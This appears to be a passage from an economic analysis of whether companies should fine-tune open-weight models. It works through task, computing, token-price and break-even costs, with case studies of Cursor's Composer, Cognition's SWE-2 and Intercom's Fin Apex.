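Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them practice environments. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 per task, a set of 1,750 tasks like Harvey's would cost between $350,000 and $3.5 million, which could exceed the computing bill. Harvey's mix of synthetic tasks and expert repairs is probably cheaper than having experts write each one.

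Environments are an additional cost. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee quoted around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive tasks as for tasks the seller can resell to competitors. A company that builds tasks from its own logs avoids this premium.

A bad task wastes computing as well as the money spent on it, so buying cheaper tasks may not save money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task. By the estimate above, Harvey spent about $1,200 per task. A company that trains on a faulty $200 task therefore loses several times what it paid for the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easy enough to hire experts, but harder to manage them and make sure they did not simply have a language model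 write the tasks.

The company also has to keep buying harder tasks as the model improves. Several interviewees wanted the model to complete a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before training began, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time.

Grading is comparatively cheap if the judge model is cheap. A judge that rereads a 10,000-token document for each of 50 criteria would read 5 billion tokens over 10,000 attempts. At current prices, that would cost $40,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $7,000 with the open model GLM 5.3, before any discount for repeated text. Harvey compared several judges with more expensive leading models and chose Kimi K2.6 for its combination of quality and efficiency.

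Testing can cost as much as grading. An agent's score varies between attempts, so Harvey ran each task in one of its legal tests eight times. Comparing the new model with the rented one on 500 tasks, with eight attempts per task for each model, would take 8,000 attempts. If each attempt costs $6, as a long coding task can, the comparison would cost $48,000.

Staff costs are the hardest to estimate from outside. In older work on leading general models, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost and hardware 47% to 67%. If the same proportions held for a specialist model, $2.1 million of computing would imply roughly $0.9 million to $2.2 million in staff costs. A small team that trains one model a year may well spend a higher share on staff, because salaries continue between training runs. Adding computing, tasks and staff gives $3.4 million to $7.9 million for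 a project on Harvey's scale.

### How long the money lasts

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. A company that had just finished training on Kimi K3 could ignore the new model, but its competitors might adopt it. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes five changes of base model for Narwhal, the coding model that the software company C3 AI trained on its own programming system. With the same training recipe, each stronger base produced a better specialist. This is a reason to retrain often, but it also means that each version has a short useful life.

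Later versions should cost less than the first because the company can reuse its environments, graders and many of its tasks, but it has to pay for the computing again. On the Harvey estimate, two retrainings a year would cost $4.3 million in chips alone.

Owning a model's weights protects a company from the model's withdrawal only if the company can also run them. The host Doubleword shut down its Inkling service on 30 October 2026 and recommended an Nvidia model as a replacement. A customer with a LoRA add-on for Inkling would have had to find another host or retrain. Companies that fine-tuned a closed model are in a worse position. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

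### Token prices in December 2026

The running cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses times the price per token. The three main prices are for new input, input that repeats what the model has just processed, and output. Repeated input is cheaper because the provider stores, or caches, the results of processing it.

The table gives prices per million tokens and applies them to two tasks. The kettle refund uses 21,000 tokens of new input, 40,500 of repeated input and 1,000 of output. The long coding task, an invented example with 200 passes, uses 120,000 tokens of new input, 14 million of repeated input (70,000 per pass) and 60,000 of output. Closed-model prices come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Open-model prices come from Together AI and Fireworks, which charge the same for most of these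 models.

| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output | Kettle refund | Long coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 22.4 cents | $8.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 21.6 cents | $6.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 11.2 cents | $4.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 5.6 cents | $2.24 |
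| Kimi K3 (open) | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 9.0 cents | $5.46 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 6.0 cents | $3.64 |
| GLM 5.3 (open) | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | 4.4 cents | $4.07 |
| Muse Spark Open (open) | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | 3.7 cents | $2.51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 0.8 cents | $0.19 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open) | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 0.5 cents | $0.47 |

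The open models are not always cheaper. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same prices for new input and output as GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper current model, and charges twice as much for repeated input. It costs about a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on the refund but well over half as much on the coding task, which consists almost entirely of repeated text. Anthropic charges the same 20 cents for repeated text and Kimi K3 charges 30 cents, so most of Kimi's price advantage disappears. An agent company that compares only the headline prices will overestimate its savings, especially for agents that work for a long time.

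The calculation assumes that the cache always works. Fireworks reports that up to 99.6% of input comes from the cache in long runs if each agent stays on the same server. The calculation also leaves out OpenAI's fee for storing text in the cache, which raises the price of new input by 25% if the text stays there for 30 minutes. Fireworks charges no such fee.

Prices per token are also not quite comparable between models, because each model splits text into tokens differently. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* reports Anthropic's notice that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards turn the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones. A model may also need more steps or more reasoning than another for the same task. Harvey rewarded its model during training for using fewer tokens. Another model, which it trained to search a law firm's past work, used 58% fewer.

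Customers who can wait for a response pay less. Fireworks halves the price for jobs that do not need an immediate answer, and OpenAI takes 40% off some models if it has eight hours to respond. Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Claude Fable 5.2. A refund agent needs to answer within seconds, but an agent that reviews contracts overnight could use these discounts.

All of these prices change quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the prices of their top models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with the latest versions, while Google ended a half-price promotion on 30 November. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 over 45 months, or close to 9% a month.

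### Running the model on one's own chips

A hosting company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, but a company that has changed a model's weights usually has to rent chips for itself and pay for them even when they are idle.

In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, one chip processed 6,083 tokens a second, or nearly 22 million an hour, on a coding-agent workload with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at 10 to 14 cents per million tokens, assuming a chip costs $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. At Together AI's price of $9.89 an hour, it would be 45 cents.

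The long coding task uses 14.2 million tokens. If SemiAnalysis counts repeated tokens in its total, the task would cost $6.40 on chips at $9.89 an hour, slightly more than renting Claude Fable 5.2. At $3.00 an hour, it would cost $1.94. A company might get close to the lower hourly rate by buying the chips. Thunder Compute puts an eight-chip system at $550,000 to $650,000. Spread over three years, a $600,000 system costs $2.85 per chip-hour before electricity, cooling and staff. But few start-ups want to own a machine that long when they replace their model every six months. How a company buys or rents its chips may affect its running cost more than which model it chooses.

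Idle time adds to the cost. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so the model needs a system of about eight B300 chips. At $9.89 per chip-hour, the system costs $58,000 a month. By SemiAnalysis's measurement, it could process about two million kettle refunds a month, at 2.8 cents each. A company with only 400,000 refunds a month would pay 14 cents each, more than the 9 cents a host charges for the untuned model. It would need about 640,000 a month to match the host's price, and probably more in practice, because customers write mostly in the daytime and the company needs enough chips for the busiest hour.

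For smaller models, the threshold is lower. Spheron's *Fireworks AI Pricing 2026* calculated that, for a model of about 70 billion weights, renting a chip became cheaper than paying Fireworks by the token once usage reached 50 to 60 million tokens a day. Spheron rents out chips, so it benefits from a low figure. The calculation also used July prices. By 30 November, Spheron was charging $3.38 an hour for the H100 chip. At that price and Fireworks' July rate of 90 cents per million tokens, the threshold is 90 million tokens a day, or about 1,400 kettle refunds.

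LoRA can reduce idle time when a company serves many versions of a model. Suppose it trains a separate version of a small model for each of 20 customers. If every version needs its own B300 chip, the company pays $144,000 a month. With LoRA, all 20 can share one chip for $7,200 a month, if that chip can handle their combined traffic. The server processes everyone's requests through the original weights W together, then adds each customer's own BA. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 64, this increases the multiplications per token by only 3%. Google Cloud's prices are consistent with a low cost of serving tuned models. It charges the same for a tuned model as for its base when the customer lets Google choose the region, and 1.5 times as much when the customer chooses it.

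The saving shrinks for the largest models. If an add-on to every part of Kimi K3 had one thirty-second as many weights as the model, as in that example, it would have 87.5 billion weights and take up 175 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An eight-chip system has 2,304 gigabytes of memory. The base model takes up 1,400 of them and the text being processed takes up much of the rest, which leaves room for a few such add-ons at most. A company that wants a version for every customer therefore has a reason to use a small base model or a low rank.

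Someone also has to keep the system working. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of deployment and hosting. Developers who had stopped using open models complained about operations more than those who still used them, but the two groups complained about cost about equally.

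### Cost per successful task

The cost per successful task is total spending on attempts, checks and repairs, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. An agent that is cheap per attempt can therefore be expensive per successful task if it often fails.

In the simplest case, a program can check for free whether an attempt worked, and the agent tries again until it succeeds. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the cost per success is c ÷ p. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Kimi K3 solved 91.2% of the questions in a web research test at $2.03 per question, or $2.23 per success. This formula favours cheaper models, because a model that costs a tenth as much per attempt has a lower cost per success even if it succeeds only one time in five. But the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a model that lacks the skill for a task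 will often fail every time.

With most office work, a person has to deal with the failures. If that costs h, the average cost of getting a task done is c + (1 − p)h. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro settles 85% of refund requests correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 settles 95%, and each failure takes $4 of a support worker's time. (The success rates and the $4 are invented.)

| Model | Model cost | Cost of failures | Total per refund |
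|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $0.06 | 15% × $4 = $0.60 | $0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.22 | 5% × $4 = $0.20 | $0.42 |

The open-weight model has the lower bill but costs over 50% more in total. The closed model is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs more than $1.56, which is the difference in model cost (15.6 cents) divided by the difference in success rate (10 points). A failure that nobody notices can cost much more than $4, for instance if the agent tells a customer that the shop has no duty to refund a faulty product.

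If fine-tuning raised the open model's success rate to 93%, its total cost would fall from 66 cents to 34. Nearly all of the benefit of a specialised model would then come from fewer failures rather than cheaper tokens. A company that measures only its model bill may therefore reject a training project that would have paid for itself, or approve one that lowers the bill but requires a larger support team.

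### The break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of tasks a month at which the savings have paid for the fixed cost by the time the model needs replacing. It depends on five quantities:

- F, the fixed cost of building the model
- L, its useful life in months
- r, the cost of a task on the rented model
- o, the cost of a task on the company's own model
- e, the share of tasks that its own model cannot finish and passes on to the rented one

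Before the change, each task costs r. Afterwards, the company's own model attempts every task, at cost o, and the rented model handles the share e, at an average cost of e × r per task. The saving per task is therefore

r − (o + e·r) = (1 − e)·r − o

With n tasks a month for L months, the total saving is n × L × [(1 − e)·r − o]. Setting this equal to F gives

n = F / (L × [(1 − e)·r − o])

If F = $3 million, L = 6, e = 0.2, r = $1.00 and o = $0.20, the saving per task is 0.8 × $1.00 − $0.20 = $0.60. One task a month therefore saves $3.60 over six months, and the break-even volume is $3 million ÷ $3.60, or about 833,000 tasks a month.

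If the rented model's price then halves, the saving per task falls to 0.8 × $0.50 − $0.20 = $0.20. The break-even volume triples to 2.5 million tasks because the company's own costs stay the same. Once r drops to $0.25, the saving is zero and the company can't break even at any volume.

| Change from the first example | Saving per task | Break-even volume per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | 833,000 |
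| Rented price halves (r = $0.50) | $0.20 | 2,500,000 |
| Own model passes on twice as many tasks (e = 0.4) | $0.40 | 1,250,000 |
| Better base model appears after three months (L = 3) | $0.60 | 1,667,000 |
| Model lasts a year (L = 12) | $0.60 | 417,000 |
| Fixed cost doubles (F = $6 million) | $0.60 | 1,667,000 |

Prices usually fall during the model's life, so using today's r makes the project look better than it is. If the rented price fell by 9% a month, as in Mozilla's figures, it would average 77 cents over the six months and the break-even volume would be about 1.2 million. The company's own costs might also fall if it can get cheaper chips.

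The share passed on is also easy to underestimate, because hard tasks tend to be long. If the 20% of tasks that go to the rented model used to account for half of the rental bill, the saving per task is 0.5 × $1.00 − $0.20 = $0.30 and the break-even volume doubles. If the harness can detect hard tasks in advance and send them straight to the rented model, the saving per task rises by 4 cents with the original numbers, and the break-even volume falls slightly to 781,000.

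Products can share one model, which spreads the fixed cost. C3 AI built Narwhal for a single use and now runs it in its programming tool, its tools for agents, customer support and searches of its documentation. All of those requests count towards n.

### Four ways to get a model

The only fixed costs of renting a closed model are the harness and testing, and the company gets each improvement or price cut without retraining. At current prices, handling a kettle refund costs 5.6 to 22.4 cents. This option is hard to beat for a new company, which does not yet have the volume to spread a fixed cost over or the logs to build tasks from.

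**Using an open model untuned, through a host,** has about the same fixed cost, and the company doesn't pay for idle chips. The refund costs between half a cent and 9 cents. Models are easy to swap, so a company can quickly find out whether its tasks are simple enough for an untuned one. If a model already settles refunds for 0.8 cents each, training could save less than a cent per refund. Even a $100,000 training project would then need more than two million refunds a month to pay for itself in six months through cheaper tokens.

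**Fine-tuning a small model** might cost $500,000. This invented but plausible budget covers 250 tasks at $1,000 each, $38,000 for 10,000 attempts on a 27-billion-weight model, and staff and testing with the rest. A small model will probably hand off more tasks. With e = 0.3, o = $0.05 and r = $1.00, it saves 65 cents per task and breaks even at 128,000 tasks a month, less than a sixth of the volume the $3 million project needs.

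Small models can do well when the work is narrow. C3 AI tested Narwhal, which has 27 billion weights and runs on one chip, on 97 programming tasks in the company's own programming system. Delgoshaie and colleagues report that Narwhal passed 74% and answered in under a second. Agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with tools for looking up the system's documentation, passed about 60% and took around two minutes. When the closed models could search the documentation only once, they passed 11%. The gap between 74% and 60% is about 14 tasks, and the company wrote the test. The test is also close to the best case for a small model, because the programming system is proprietary and the closed models had not learned it. Both closed models have since had several successors.

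Harvey reports similar savings from two models smaller than Tenet's base. A tuned GLM-5.2 fills in tables from large sets of documents and costs about a tenth as much per cell as the strongest alternatives. A tuned Qwen 3.8 27B finds relevant past work for 90% less per query than leading closed models. Harvey runs both as tools that a more general model can call, so each handles a single kind of work.

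**Fine-tuning a very large model** costs several million dollars by the estimates above, and the model needs at least eight expensive chips to run. This option makes no sense for refunds. If the alternative is GPT-6.2 Sol at 5.6 cents per refund and the company's own model costs 2.8 cents on fully used chips, a $3 million project with e = 0.2 needs about 30 million refunds a month.

The result is different for long, expensive tasks, such as the coding task that costs $6.16 on Claude Fable 5.2. With e = 0.2, F = $3 million and L = 6 as before, the break-even volume is about 388,000 tasks a month if the company's own model costs $3.64 per task to run, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro through a host. If chips cost $3.00 an hour, the company's model costs $1.94 per task and the break-even volume is about 167,000. On rented chips at $9.89 an hour, the company's model costs more per task than the closed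 one, so it doesn't break even at any volume.

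## Evidence from coding and customer service

Whether a specialised model is worth the money depends on how often it succeeds and what it costs to run, and few companies publish either figure. Two of the fullest accounts come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Intercom, which sells Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions for other businesses. Both companies used to rent their main models, but in March 2026, within about a week of each other, they launched their own models to do that work.

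### Composer 2 and its base

Cursor considered three open-weight models as the base for Composer 2: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Kimi K2.5 answered 83.2% of a set of programming questions correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 68.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 was better at predicting Cursor's code and at keeping track of edits, but Kimi K2.5 was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored how well the models worked as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes that ability greatly. Without further training, GLM-5 scored 42.7% on Cursor's own agent test and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%.

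Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 in the two stages described earlier. The first stage was training on code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens and then 256,000, and the second was reinforcement learning. A long task can involve more text than the model can take in at once, so the model learned to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The reward for the finished task also applied to the summaries, which taught the model what to keep.

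Cursor tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new tasks or, as some researchers argue, mostly makes it more reliable at solutions it could already find. It gave the model several attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt worked. That score rose during training along with the average, which suggests that the model also learned to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

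The table shows the results in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from Cursor's harness and the second from the model's maker. The exception is Claude's first figure on Terminal-Bench, which comes from the test's public leaderboard and was measured with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
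| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

Composer 2 beat its base model, Moonshot's Kimi, by 25 points on CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs in several programming languages, the gain was 8.6 points when Kimi was run in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 points over the score Moonshot published. The training probably taught the model, in part, to use Cursor's tools and interpret its users' terse requests. That is useful to Cursor, whose customers work in the same harness, but the public tests are better evidence of whether training made Kimi a better programmer in general.

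GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests, even though Cursor counted five Terminal-Bench tasks as failures because OpenAI's safety filters had blocked them. Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but trailed it on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 was either 3.7 points ahead of Claude or 3.7 behind, depending on which of Claude's two scores one uses.

### The undisclosed base and the 85% share

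Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's staff examined Composer 2 and identified the base, which Cursor then confirmed. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss". Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, so the complaint was that it had not disclosed the base. The omission also made the launch results harder to judge, because readers could not compare Composer 2 with the model it started from. When Cursor released the next version in May, it named Kimi K2.5 in the announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*.

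Cursor defended itself by saying that it had done most of the work. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's share of the total computing at 85%.

If Moonshot's training was 15% of the total computing, Cursor used about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot (85 ÷ 15). By the earlier estimate, pre-training Kimi K2, from which Moonshot developed K2.5, cost about $7.5 million. At the same cost per operation, Cursor's share would have cost about $43 million, with a range of $20 million to $95 million. The true figure could be higher, since the estimate leaves out the training Moonshot added to make K2.5. It could also be lower if newer chips reduced Cursor's cost per operation. Either way, Cursor probably spent at least ten times as much on computing as Harvey did on Tenet. Starting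 from an open model saved Cursor the cost of the initial general training, but most of the computing came after that.

Cursor has enough users to justify such a sum. Suppose each task on Composer 2.5 costs Cursor 55 cents to run and replaces one that would have cost $4.37 on GPT-5.5. (Both figures are average costs per task on CursorBench, calculated from list prices.) Cursor would save $3.82 per task, so it would recover $43 million in six months at about 1.9 million tasks a month. The Decoder reports that Cursor had more than a million daily users in March, so two tasks per user per month would be enough. A company with 10,000 users would need each of them to run nearly 190 tasks a month.

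### Composer 2.5 on Cursor's test

Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2, so comparing them shows unusually clearly what further post-training adds. For the newer version, Cursor used many more synthetic tasks and gave the model written hints where it went wrong. If it called an unsuitable tool, for example, the training program inserted a note about better ones and used the corrected output to teach the model.

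Cursor also trains Composer on live use. It releases a version to customers, uses their interactions as rewards, and can ship an improved version several times a day. The refund company could not use customer outcomes as directly, because programmers usually see within minutes whether a change works, while a shop may wait weeks to learn that a refund was wrong.

In July, Cursor published scores for 36 models and settings on a harder version of its test. These are some of them:

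| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Fable 5, medium | 69.8% | $8.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| **Composer 2.5** | **63.2%** | **$0.55** |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 59.2% | $2.22 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| **Composer 2** | **52.2%** | **$0.56** |
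| Kimi K2.6 | 47.6% | $1.27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Cursor's first round of training raised Kimi K2.5's score by 20 points, and the second added another 11. Moonshot was also improving its own models, and by July its Kimi K2.7 Code had matched Composer 2 without any training from Cursor, though at more than three times the cost per task.

Composer 2.5 has as many weights as Kimi K2.5 and used 60% more tokens per task, yet its cost is 37% lower. Cursor calculated the costs from published prices and sets Composer's price itself, so the difference may not reflect what the models cost to run. Composer may be cheaper to run, since Cursor trained extra layers to speed it up, but Cursor may also be selling it at a thin margin or at a loss.

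Customers can use the formula for the cost of failures to work out when a better model is worth its price. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, costs $7.72 more per task at medium effort than Composer 2.5, and its success rate is 6.6 percentage points higher. It is cheaper overall only if a failed task costs more than $7.72 ÷ 0.066, or $117. That is perhaps the price of one or two hours of a programmer's time, so Composer suits routine changes that are easy to check, while Claude Fable 5 is the better choice for work in which a mistake could take an afternoon to find.

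### Outside tests of Composer 2.5

Cursor wrote and ran CursorBench, and trained its model in the same harness. The best outside check is Artificial Analysis's coding index, which combines three sets of software tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the index in Cursor's command-line tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, both at high effort settings. When Artificial Analysis ran the two closed models in Cursor's tool, they scored below Composer 2.5.

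So Composer was the best of the three for people already using Cursor, but those willing to change tools could do slightly better with a closed model. Composer was also much cheaper and quicker. Its fast version cost an average of 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Composer took 6.7 minutes per task, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 took 17.7 minutes at maximum effort and 8.8 at medium.

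Composer is weaker on some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent uses a computer's command line, Cursor reports 69.3% for Composer 2.5, about the same as Opus 4.7 (69.4%) but well behind GPT-5.5 (82.7%). The figures for the two closed models come from their developers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, all three models were within three points of one another.

These results come from fixed sets of tasks. A stronger test would randomly assign customers' requests to Composer or a closed model and compare how much of each model's code they kept after a week. Customers choose the model in Cursor and may well send the hardest jobs to the most expensive one, so ordinary usage figures could make Composer look better than it is.

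Composer 2.5's price advantage has also narrowed since May. The standard version costs 50 cents per million tokens of new input, 20 cents for repeated input and $2.50 for output. The fast version costs $3.00, 50 cents and $15.00. The long coding task priced earlier, with its 14 million repeated tokens, would cost $3.01 on the standard version and $8.26 on the fast one. At December prices, the same task would cost $2.24 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $6.16 on Claude Fable 5.2, if each model used the same number of tokens. Composer 2.5 was about a tenth of the price of its rivals in the spring, but it can now cost more than some of them, at least on work that consists mostly of repeated input.

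### From Composer to Grok

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times as much total computing. Grok 4.5, which appears to be that model, came out on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how programmers and agents work together. The data also covered finance, legal work and other office tasks, so Grok 4.5 is a more general model than Composer.

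Grok 4.5's training data also accidentally included an older copy of Cursor's code. Cursor warned that this gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, whose tasks come from work on that code. Keeping a private test out of the training data is harder when the same company supplies both.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, valued at $60 billion, on 14 August. Between then and the end of September, Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue for SpaceX, or about $4.6 billion a year, according to SpaceX's accounts as reported in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). The figure does not separate Composer from the closed models that Cursor resells. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, but it keeps Cursor's harness, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that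 customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google, several open-weight models and, for now, OpenAI's models, which SpaceX had expected to lose access to on 12 November.

The newer Grok 4.7 is also available in the product. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, Cursor lists it at 1,695 Elo points, between Claude Fable 5.1 (1,735) and GPT-6 Astra (1,542).

An open-weight base gave Cursor a competitive model within months, when it had no general model of its own. But by July its most capable model was no longer built on an open base, and by August Cursor belonged to a model provider. Cursor still sells Composer 2.5 and has promised more models of that size, so it seems to regard the smaller specialist as a cheap option alongside a large general model. Few application companies will find a partner with a million chips, so most could not train a model from scratch as Cursor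 did.

### Cognition's SWE-2

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent that works through tasks on its own, and trains a series of coding models called SWE. It also runs FrontierCode, a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the original 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

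Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives results on two versions of the test. Tasks in the newer version require changes to 67% more files and are graded more strictly.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

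SWE-2 scored less than five points behind the best closed model on the older test and ahead of three others. On the newer test, it was more than 21 points behind and ranked last of the six models. Cognition published this result about its own model, which makes it more credible than a favourable result would be.

SWE-2's score may have dropped because the model had learned the kind of task in the older test particularly well, or because it lacks the general ability that bigger changes demand. The second explanation would also fit Grok, Gemini and Muse Wonder, which lost about 20 points each. In either case, an application company that tests its specialist model only on the work it does today could overestimate how well the model will handle more demanding requests from customers.

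### Fin's change of model

Coding tests can check whether a change works by running the program. Customer service rarely has such a check, so the evidence from Intercom depends mainly on how customers behave.

Fin's main model, which writes the answers, was first a version of GPT and later Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026 Intercom replaced it with Fin Apex 1.0 for nearly all English-language chats and emails. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes the new model as faster and far cheaper than any alternative, with fewer hallucinations (made-up statements), but gives no figures. It doesn't name the base model, but it argues that open-weight models are now good enough for specialist training to make them better at particular jobs, which suggests that Apex started from one.

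According to Intercom, Fin settles 73.1% of conversations without a human when it runs on Apex 1.0, compared with 71.1% on the closed models the company tested. Intercom lists GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that Apex beat. Both were strong models at the time, although Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6.

The most striking result came from one customer, a large gaming company, whose resolution rate rose "overnight" from 68% to 75%, so the share of conversations left for human staff fell from 32% to 25%, or by about 22%. Intercom chose which customer to report, and the result only compares performance before and after the switch. A change in the questions players asked that week, perhaps after a new release, could account for some of the difference. The old model was Sonnet 4.0, which Anthropic had since replaced with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and moving to a newer closed model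 might have produced part of the gain without any training. The two-point gap is therefore more relevant to a company deciding whether to build its own model.

### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second case includes customers who gave up, went to a competitor, phoned instead or believed a wrong answer. For example, if an agent wrongly tells the owner of a faulty kettle that the shop owes her nothing and she leaves, the conversation counts as resolved.

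The confirmed cases are better evidence, but they also involve some judgement. Fin's product page describes a separate Intercom model that marks each customer's reply as positive, negative or neither, and detects whether the conversation has ended. If Intercom uses these labels to count confirmed resolutions, its reported results depend partly on its own model. Intercom also charges by the resolution, so it has a financial interest in a generous count. Any such bias would matter less in a comparison between two models if it affected both equally, and more if one model's writing made customers more likely to say thank you or to leave.

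Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 73.1% and 71.1% at this scale. With 10,000 conversations for each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.2 points either way, and Fin handles 20,000 conversations in little more than an hour. Intercom could easily run a fair test by assigning each new conversation at random to one of the two models, but it did not describe how it divided the conversations. If Apex received more of the easy ones, or if the company measured the models in different weeks, a two-point gap could appear between equally good models.

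### What two points are worth

In March, Fin was resolving almost 2 million conversations a week. At a resolution rate of 73.1%, that means about 2.74 million conversations in total. An increase of two percentage points in that rate equals about 54,700 more resolutions a week.

Fin launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. At that price, 2 million resolutions a week would bring in $103 million a year, which fits Intercom's statement that Fin had nearly $100 million in recurring revenue. The extra 54,700 resolutions would add about $54,000 a week, or $2.8 million a year.

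Intercom's customers would gain more than Intercom. If each unresolved conversation costs $4 in a support worker's time, the same invented figure as in the refund example, the extra resolutions would save customers $219,000 a week. After Intercom's fee, they would keep about $165,000 a week, or $8.6 million a year. On these assumptions, customers get three-quarters of the benefit of a better model because Intercom charges a fixed price for each result.

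The extra $2.8 million would not pay for the people who built Apex. Intercom's AI group had about 60 members, who would cost $18 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, though they also do much other work. Savings on the model bill have to cover much of the difference. If Apex saved 10 cents on each of the 2.74 million weekly conversations, Intercom would gain $14 million a year, five times as much as from the extra resolutions. Intercom has stressed the higher resolution rate, which is what its customers care about, but the lower cost may be worth more to the company.

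### Apex 2.0 and the model for procedures

Intercom has since released Apex 2.0. According to Fin's page, customers confirm 8.6% more resolutions than they did with the first version, and hallucinations fell by 16.5%, both in relative terms. If customers had previously confirmed a resolution in 30 of every 100 conversations, they would now do so in about 32.6. The overall resolution rate could have risen by less, because some of those customers might previously have left without replying and been counted as resolved anyway. The hallucination figure comes without a starting rate, so readers cannot tell how common hallucinations still are.

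Apex 2.0 uses both a stronger base model and new training data. Intercom did not measure their effects separately, so some of the improvement may be due to the new base's developer. Cursor kept the same base from Composer 2 to 2.5, so that gain clearly came from its own work.

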